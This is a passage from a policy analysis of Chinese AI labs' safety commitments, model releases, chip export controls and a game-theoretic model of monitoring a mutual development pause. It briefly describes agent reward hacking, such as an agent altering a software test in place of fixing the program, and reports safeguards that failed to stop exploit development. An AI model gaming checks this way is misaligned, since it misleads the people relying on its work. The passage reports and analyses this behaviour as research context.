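The seventeen companies agreed to "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text does not specify who will check on them, so most of what is known about compliance comes from the companies themselves. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories reportedly disclosed how they had carried out the commitments. These disclosures are some evidence of compliance, although companies reporting on themselves will rarely mention tests they skipped.

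A dispute about DeepSeek arose the same month. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that the organisers restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, and that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A critic called the article highly misleading, saying there was no second round, only an AIIA plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign.

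The two accounts disagree about whether there was anything to sign, and the question remains open. DeepSeek's absence means nothing if the critic is right, but if AI Frontiers is right, DeepSeek declined to repeat some voluntary promises in a slightly stronger form. Either way, its absence would reveal little about whether DeepSeek would slow down, because neither account describes the new text as including a promise to stop.

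The Seoul text requires companies to publish a safety framework, and it is easier to check whether they have. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul text had fulfilled it. Moonshot, which signed neither text when they first appeared, has no published framework either, according to the *Kimi OK Computer* entry in the AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents hosted at MIT.

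Western companies have complied better than Chinese ones, but unevenly. The leading American developers have published frameworks, while France's Mistral was on the same list of missing signatories as the three Chinese companies. AI Frontiers calls compliance worldwide "patchy". The standard is also not very demanding, and Western companies mostly decide for themselves which test results to publish.

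Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* calls Chinese companies' safety practices "much worse" than those of their American counterparts. It is an opinion piece in favour of restricting chip sales, and stressing the contrast helps its case. Tests by outsiders are better evidence. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards were mixed and allowed it to help build tools for exploiting security flaws. The centre finished this work on 8 July, about three weeks after the model became available to download.

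Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before the weights were released, British and American government testers examined the model's hacking skills for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). It had not promised to wait for the testers' approval, but it also did not treat the finding as a reason to stop.

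### Safety research and testing in China

Chinese institutes do more frontier safety work than the companies' published frameworks suggest. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks, along with an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models based on it. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step, because Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception, AI that carries out its own research, or AI help with biological and chemical weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed that the risks tested and the methods used had moved closer to those of American and British testers.

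The Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute. This could be useful if the two sides ever negotiated a limit based on dangerous abilities, such as an agreement not to release any model that passes a certain hacking test. If Chinese and American testers ran the same software on the same model, they could compare results directly and would have less to argue about. They would still need access to the model, and shared testing would not uncover models that nobody had declared.

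Concordia AI has since started to monitor models regularly. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the monitoring platform on 19 July, five days after publishing the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what Concordia AI called a key threshold. The two sets of results may not be comparable, because the platform changed in between, but they suggest that safeguards were not keeping up with models' capabilities.

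Concordia AI can publish such findings but cannot make developers act on them, and most developers seem to have other priorities. Chinese practitioners at the Shanghai conference in July told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as obeying government rules, which the laboratories already find burdensome, and pay little attention to loss of control. People close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information.

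Some developers argued that American chip controls make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to test less thoroughly. They said that if the US government cared about safety, it would let them have more chips. These developers have an interest in getting more chips, and nothing guarantees that they would use the extra computing power for tests. But their underlying point is reasonable, because testing and training need the same machines and a company in a hurry will usually favour training.

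The companies also do some technical safety work. Concordia AI's October newsletter covers DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. An agent hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by altering a software test instead of repairing the program. Western researchers study this problem because a more capable agent might cheat in more dangerous ways. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to solve it, because customers don't want agents that fake their work. A company racing to lead in AI would do the same research, so the research is poor evidence of restraint.

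A shared testing standard might get more support than a slowdown. Several of the people Graylin and colleagues spoke to suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Many Americans have the same doubt about China, and in an assurance game such doubt can prevent an agreement that both sides would prefer.

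### CnAISDA and the scientists behind it

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. International meetings, including the one at Bletchley, made the subject more respectable in China. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, a group of well-connected Chinese experts built something similar that Beijing could accept.

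CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, and its Chinese name includes the word "network". The members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the think tank that announced the companies' pledge. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. A more surprising member is a ministry-run centre for industrial development with little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry's interests.

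CnAISDA has almost no power over companies, so if an American negotiator asked it to halt a training run, it would have to relay the request. It does not test models, although some of its members do, and it does not appear to be set up for substantial domestic work. AI Frontiers, whose article draws on the same research by Singer and colleagues, reported in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official from the state planning agency has publicly confirmed that the government backs it, but the exact relationship is unclear.

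Its influence depends on the people involved. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public spokesperson. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, gives it scientific standing. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Yao and Xue are both at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues find that the university is well represented among Chinese experts who have publicly expressed concern about catastrophic risks. In July 2026 Xue joined foreign researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, at a Concordia AI forum on open weights, self-improving AI and global governance.

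Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another of CnAISDA's leading figures, has given some of the bluntest warnings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributions from about 40 experts. They warned that AI could threaten international security "and even human survival", and that people might lose control as AI approaches superintelligence. The report is connected to the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, so the authorities evidently consider the subject acceptable.

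However, the same newsletter covers a state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority, which suggests that the topic is acceptable but not urgent. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This is more than the seventeen companies promised, but no Chinese company has to observe such a threshold.

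Singer and colleagues believe that the experts are genuinely worried, while the government probably backs them mainly because it wants a voice in international discussions. A body that Beijing created for diplomatic reasons can still bring scientists' worries to the leadership, and Singer and colleagues thought that a 2025 speech by Xi might already reflect the scientists' influence. The body could also be a channel for technical talks with Washington, but the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but it makes American researchers more cautious about contact.

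### What companies held back in 2026

Three events between August and October 2026 come closest to restraint by Chinese companies: Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table adds the July release of Kimi K3 for comparison, because Moonshot also published that model's weights after a delay.

| Event | What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
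|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July | The weights | 11 days | Technical preparation with partners |
| GLM-5.3, August | The weights, with early access for selected security partners | Two weeks | The model's hacking ability |
| ByteDance's safety department, October | Nothing | Not applicable | More capable and autonomous models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Some hacking ability, by removing training data | Permanently, in this version | To avoid releasing open weights that extend the frontier of hacking |

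#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This kind of staged release is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool.

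The danger was real. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed Fable 5 at turning a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 78.0 for Fable 5. In two months, Z.ai had closed more than half the gap between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 on that test.

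Z.ai wrote on the card that these abilities had "developed faster than we expected". That may be true, but according to Axios, Z.ai had specifically trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai showed slight restraint by waiting two weeks to publish the model, but it did not hold back from developing the model's ability to find security flaws.

Z.ai's two-week safety delay was also only three days longer than an ordinary one. Moonshot waited 11 days to publish Kimi K3 in July, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says the company was working out technical details with partners and wanted a reliable rollout. Any safety testing Z.ai did during its two weeks would matter more than the length of the delay, but the model card gives only the model's abilities and no results from the additional safety tests that TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding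 benchmark* (2026) says the company had planned.

Z.ai has since published the weights, and the model card shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month. The company had acknowledged beforehand that it could not control how people would modify or use them. It argued that defenders needed open models too, and had some evidence for this. The software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

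#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot gave up more to limit its model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the data and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. If the score is the share of tests passed, the filtered model failed 19% of them, twice the other version's 9.5%.

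This counts as restraint here because Moonshot deliberately released a narrower model than it could have. It is also harder to undo than a refusal that a user can bypass with prompts, although a skilled team with the weights could restore some of the missing ability through training. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot only slowed the growth of a dangerous skill. It also planned to publish the weights by 4 November, 11 days after the announcement, as it had with Kimi K3.

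Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is relevant to reciprocity because the limit depends on the best models in the world. If American companies release a better hacking model, Moonshot can release a more dangerous one too. If they stopped, Moonshot's rule would keep its open models below the current frontier unless someone else advanced it.

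The rule is therefore the closest thing in the companies' record to a policy of responding to American restraint. But it is only one company's aim, which is far from a promise. It covers one skill and applies only to open weights, so Moonshot could train a stronger model and keep it private. Moonshot also did not say it was holding back because anyone else had.

The decision has other plausible explanations. Eight days before the announcement, Chinese ministries had proposed banning exports of AI that generates malicious software. Moonshot had presumably chosen its training data before the ministries published their draft, but it may have known what was coming. American pressure may also have mattered. According to Transformer, the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions on companies that train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called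 distillation. Chinese laboratories also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so Moonshot would probably want foreign customers to think its models are safe.

#### ByteDance

In October, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. It will work on keeping agents within their instructions and on preventing misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* cites a Chinese newspaper, The Paper, which called this the first such department at a frontier AI laboratory in China. In an internal email, ByteDance promised more work with outside evaluators. The unit set out to recruit 10 researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

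In December 2024, ByteDance's cloud business and sixteen other companies promised specialist safety teams as part of the AIIA commitments. If the claim to be first is correct, no Chinese frontier laboratory had a department for advanced risks until October 2026, and the signatories had interpreted that promise loosely for almost two years. They may have had teams for content or data security, and TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) describes a separate ByteDance department that dates from August.

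The new department's name resembles that of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so ByteDance may well have borrowed from American practice. But borrowing a way to organise safety work is different from slowing down because a rival has. ByteDance's stated reason was that its models were becoming more capable and autonomous, which would have been true whatever American companies did.

#### Was any of this reciprocity?

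In the summer of 2026, some American companies were slowing releases over security risks, which makes that period a very rough test of how Chinese companies respond to Western restraint. Axios concluded that Chinese companies were "forging ahead" and training their open models to be better at hacking. Z.ai is best described as copying a mild form of the American caution about releases while using the opportunity to catch up. Critics of a unilateral pause predict roughly this response, but it is a poor guide to how Chinese companies would respond to a mutual pause, because the American companies had not stopped developing stronger models or asked for anything in return.

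The differences between the Chinese companies also suggest that they made their own decisions. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after two weeks, but under Moonshot's October rule it might have had to withhold the model, which beat the leading American models it was compared with on one hacking test. If Beijing had told its companies to match American restraint, their practices would probably have looked more alike.

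### Open weights

Chinese companies kept releasing their best models openly. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed in August and set off a debate in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press infers that Chinese officials did not consider the open release of these models an unacceptable risk. That seems right, because a government that can keep a chatbot off the market over its political answers could have intervened.

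Company leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that they were under no government pressure to close their models. DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, intends to keep its models open. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that the authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most capable models. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories had not heard about the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that the restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. The October export proposals exempt technology that is already public, which best fits the third explanation.

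A company cannot recall published weights, so an agreement that only allowed governments to withdraw dangerous models would do little about Chinese ones. If testers discovered that GLM-5.3 could help make a biological weapon, hundreds of thousands of copies would already be outside Z.ai's control. A limit would have to apply before release, and preferably before training.

The gap between American and Chinese models has made open release less dangerous so far. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall in June 2026 as an OpenAI model from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. That gave defenders four to six months to prepare for abilities like these before anyone could download them. If American companies paused and Chinese companies kept publishing their best work, that warning time would shrink and then disappear. Supporters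 of a mutual agreement would therefore want it to cover open release, and critics of a unilateral pause could cite the same risk.

Chinese companies may close more of their models for reasons unrelated to safety. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's researchers favoured open release because of what it allowed them to build, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance publishes only some of its models, and company leaders in Shanghai described Alibaba's decision to keep certain models closed as a business matter. If the marketing teams get their way, Chinese companies will publish fewer powerful models, and outsiders could easily mistake a commercial decision for restraint.

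## Chip export controls and China's shortage of computing power

A shortage of chips can also look like restraint. China has about a tenth of the world's computing power for AI, partly because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips. In November 2026 it also moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. The shortage makes it harder for China to take the lead during an American pause. It also affects what each side could offer in return for a mutual pause and how long a deal could last.

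### From chip sales to rented chips

Under the controls, anyone who wants to send a covered chip to China has to apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. This includes chips made abroad with American technology.

Washington at first restricted individual Chinese firms. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, describe the rules of October 2022 as a decisive shift towards restricting computing power itself. Nvidia responded by making a compliant chip for Chinese customers, the H800, which DeepSeek used for its V3 and R1 models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration then required licences for the H20, another chip meant for China, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for its inventory.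 Later the administration licensed sales of the more powerful H200.

These rules mostly controlled where a chip went, so a Chinese developer that could not import the best Nvidia chips could rent them in Malaysia. BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November to close this route, and it took effect four days later. Under the rule's main test, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned from there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to Barnett's *The Closing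 Window* (2026), so the rule also affects customers that use far too few chips to train one.

BIS counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers based in the United States. The rules still leave a large gap, because a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

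### How much computing power China has

The research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate who has been acquiring AI chips. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports that the United States took 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

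The difference is also visible in individual data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the 60 largest in operation or under construction. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

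Chinese chipmakers are gaining share of their domestic market, but market share is a poor measure of supply. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that they had passed half of the market by July, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect the share to go much higher. If Nvidia left China entirely, Chinese chipmakers' share would rise to 100%, but the country's developers would have fewer chips.

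Chip output is a better guide to China's shortage of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. The Hudson Institute estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million on the American side. Both institutes favour strict controls, so they have a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker. But CFR's assumptions about Huawei were deliberately generous, and several small competitors would not close a gap of this size.

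Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, projects how the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms might change.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows well | Gap in 2030 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
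| Enforce limits on renting and smuggling, and withdraw H200 licences | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Without the stricter measures, the 2027 gap in the second scenario would be sixfold. Rented chips, smuggled chips and H200s would therefore supply about half of China's computing power that year. American enforcement thus matters a great deal in the short run, but by 2030 China's own factories matter at least as much.

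### Why estimates of the capability gap disagree

China has a tenth of the world's computing power, but its models lag American ones by far less than that share might suggest. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. That figure predates Kimi K3, every model from GLM-5.2 onwards and the American models released since. Later estimates vary. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China and a group of rich democracies at parity in AI models but far apart in chips and cloud computing. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

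| Comparison | Date of the models or estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2's overall capability | June 2026 | About six months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2's hacking ability | June 2026 | About four months |
| Goujon and colleagues | August 2026 | Parity |
| CyberGym, GLM-5.3 against Fable 5 | August 2026 | Slight Chinese lead |
| ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 against Fable 5 | August 2026 | 54.4 against 78.0 |
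| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to nine months, as a possibility |

Much of the disagreement comes from the units, because a model that trails by a small percentage on a test can still be half a year behind. Suppose the best score on an old test rises steadily from 94 to 97 in a year, while the best score on a harder test rises steadily from 20 to 60. A model six months behind scores 95.5 on the old test, less than 2% below the best score, and 40 on the harder test, a third below the best score.

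The choice of task matters just as much, as GLM-5.3's results on the two hacking tests show. Goujon and colleagues were rating competitiveness, and a cheap model can compete well with a better, more expensive one. Release dates can also mislead, because when American companies hold models back for safety reasons, a comparison of public models makes China look closer to the United States than it is.

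The estimates in months are the most useful for assessing the objection to a pause, because they suggest how soon China could catch up if American companies stopped. They are only a rough guide, since copying a known result is easier than finding a new one.

### Is the shortage slowing Chinese developers?

The Hudson Institute notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. They have a reason to overstate the problem, since they would like the controls lifted, but admitting weakness also risks putting off investors and customers.

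A week after the new rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

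These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's is a worst-case forecast. BIS may grant some licences. Z.ai's delay is also partly due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation. But the price of renting a B300 for an hour fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving.

Chinese developers have adapted in several ways. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. Chinese developers also made more copies of open language-model projects to work on around major American policy events, an increase about twelve times as large as that among American developers. This is a correlation, and DeepSeek's success may explain some of the increase. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model released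 on 23 November, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Chinese companies have rented and smuggled chips to meet computing needs that efficiency gains could not. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, based partly on an average server price too high for ordinary machines. Customs records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the totals are uncertain, but the smuggling trade is unlikely to be small.

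The Cipher Brief argues that the controls gained time but pushed Chinese companies to find ways to progress without relying on more chips. This is only partly right. Efficiency has let these companies stay within months of the frontier, but they still need a great deal of foreign hardware, as Moonshot's fear of losing rented chips suggests.

### The H200s that China hardly ordered

Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips, although Washington has been willing to license sales. A government that wanted the most powerful AI as soon as possible would have encouraged them to buy as many as they could. CFR thinks H200 sales could significantly erode the American advantage, which suggests China gave up something valuable. Rhodium attributes the choice to Beijing's effort to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow.

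The low volume of orders is therefore evidence against the view that China is sprinting for superintelligence ahead of every other goal. It suggests that Beijing either doesn't expect a decisive breakthrough in the next few years or thinks that depending on Washington is the greater danger. In the second case, China could still be racing. If it has a ten-year plan, it might accept weaker models now to gain a supply of chips that no American president can cut off.

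Companies may also have had commercial reasons to hesitate. Washington could withdraw the licences at any time, and until November a developer could rent newer chips overseas without importing anything. The orders are therefore better evidence of Beijing's industrial policy than of its view of AI risk. China was also not responding to Western restraint, so this sacrifice does not count as reciprocity.

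### What the shortage does to a bargain

China has less to lose from restraint while it is short of computing power. If Moonshot can release a major model only once a year, a treaty that allowed one a year would not constrain it. Beijing might sign such a treaty because it would give up little, which may also be why it signed the nuclear test ban. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but China's signature would be weaker evidence of goodwill.

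How much Beijing thinks it would give up by agreeing to a freeze depends on how it expects the gap in computing power to change. A freeze while America is ahead would preserve the American advantage. If Chinese leaders believe Rhodium's more favourable projections, in which the gap shrinks to between three and five times by 2030, they have a reason to wait and negotiate from a better position. If they fear a gap of 17 times, they should want a freeze soon.

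The controls also give Washington something to trade. It could offer licences for overseas data centres in return for inspected limits on training. BIS says Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, so Bessent could discuss both the licences and the limits in the AI talks. Rented chips would suit such a deal better than exported ones because an operator in a third country can switch them off. In Patell and Guest's terms, rented chips would be a "reducible cost".

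The offer has two weaknesses. China's lack of interest in the H200 suggests that Beijing would give up less for American chips than Washington hopes, though Moonshot's worry about its rented capacity suggests that Chinese companies would give up more. Also, many of the Americans who want a slowdown don't want to sell the chips. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and its allies think the United States can pace itself only if China slows down in parallel, which for them means tighter controls.

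That position can easily look like containment to Beijing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says openly that the controls are meant to limit access to advanced AI by limiting access to chips. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, traces how the controls spread across large parts of the chip and computing industries after Washington had presented them as narrow. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the United States aims to undermine China's ability to make advanced chips at all. A Chinese official who has watched this for four years could reasonably see a proposed limit on training as the next control, with a safety argument attached. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which probably strengthened that suspicion.

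Americans could answer that suspicion more easily if the limit also required them to give something up. A cap that American companies would reach within months and Chinese companies within years would restrict the American companies first. A ban on training above the present Chinese level would do this even more clearly, but the United States would give up much of its lead.

The shortage also makes slow progress nearly useless as evidence of intent. GLM-5.5 is late, and an observer who knew only that might conclude that Z.ai was being careful. But if a China short of chips had a 90% chance of falling behind schedule whether or not it was willing to reciprocate, an observer who thought there was a 30% chance it was willing should still think so after the delay. The same applies to any future slowdown in Chinese releases while the November rule is in force. The behavior of Chinese companies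 when they have plenty of chips would be much better evidence.

### A model of how long an agreement could last

Computing power also affects whether each side could trust an agreement once it had signed one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to absorb. In the simplest version, the follower catches up after

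ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months,

where G is the gap in capability, a is the follower's own research speed and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by absorbing the leader's discoveries. In Gan's main example, absorption accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, and the follower needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has halted. A leader that paused alone would therefore have a year before it lost its position, about twice what its six-month lead suggests.

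In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but the agreement becomes more fragile because both keep installing chips, so a follower that secretly resumes research later in the pause can catch up faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time.

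Gan then asks how much monitoring this requires. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being stopped gets 3.2, while one that keeps waiting as its rival advances gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. With a probability q of catching it in time, cheating is worth

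3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q = 3.2 − 2.2q.

This equals the 2.5 from compliance when q is about 32%. In this example, a roughly one-in-three chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Monitoring costs more as the window for a response gets shorter, because inspectors must find violations faster to keep the same 32% chance of catching them in time. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, since that is all it gains from the agreement compared with racing. With Gan's baseline costs, spending reaches this limit when the window falls below 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of the pause.

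| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable response window | Last month in which cooperation is sustainable |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Twice the baseline | 13.8 months | None |

Doubling the cost of monitoring prevents the agreement from starting, because the follower's window is only 12 months even on the first day. Halving it keeps the agreement going until about month 32. Monitoring is still affordable then, but only about four months of the planned 36-month pause remain, which is too little time for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. If a country needs two months to restart its research after discovering a violation, the baseline agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

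China's shortage of chips means it would take longer to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement could begin. But Gan's main example is more favorable to an agreement than the present situation. Its follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, while China has about a seventh of America's. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so a seventh of the chips gives about 0.38 of the leader's speed. Gan's two nearest cases, with speeds of 0.27 and 0.42, last until months 8.0 and 2.5. The comparison is rough because national totals include chips that serve customers, but it suggests that cheap monitoring would matter even more than the main example implies.

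If the United States offers China chips in exchange for restraint, each chip it sells makes an agreement more attractive to China but also shortens the time the United States would have to respond to a violation.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the numbers are not a forecast. The model has no false alarms, and it includes the money spent on inspections but not the military secrets they might expose. Governments in the model don't renegotiate the agreement or change how many chips they buy because of it. A treaty that also limited new data centres would slow the clock, perhaps considerably. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the main example the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting.

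Even if its assumptions hold, the model shows only that cooperation could last. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two governments that each expected the other to race would still do so. Fear of the technology can also make an agreement harder to sustain. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to cheating with a deadly race. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, so the agreement is sustainable only from then until month 10.4.

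### Counting the chips

Gan's model treats monitoring as a cost, but inspectors would first have to find the hardware. Barnett describes a system in which governments gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and prohibit training runs above a set size. New chips are relatively easy to track because few factories make advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and smuggled chips are the hardest because they leave few formal records. Governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement or refuse to let inspectors into military sites.

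Liang's figures suggest that inspectors would have to visit many sites, although Barnett is reassured that chips are concentrated in relatively few large data centres. The 60 or so largest sites, including some under construction, represent about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, so inspectors who visited all of them would miss most of it. The limit would also need regular revision, because developers keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At the slow end, a model that takes 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years.

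The export controls limit how many chips China has, but they have also made this job harder by giving Chinese companies a reason to hide some of them. A complete Chinese declaration would have to include hardware that the United States never allowed into China, and Washington would probably have to promise not to punish the companies that disclosed it.

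## The AI Plus plan and the fast-follower reading of China

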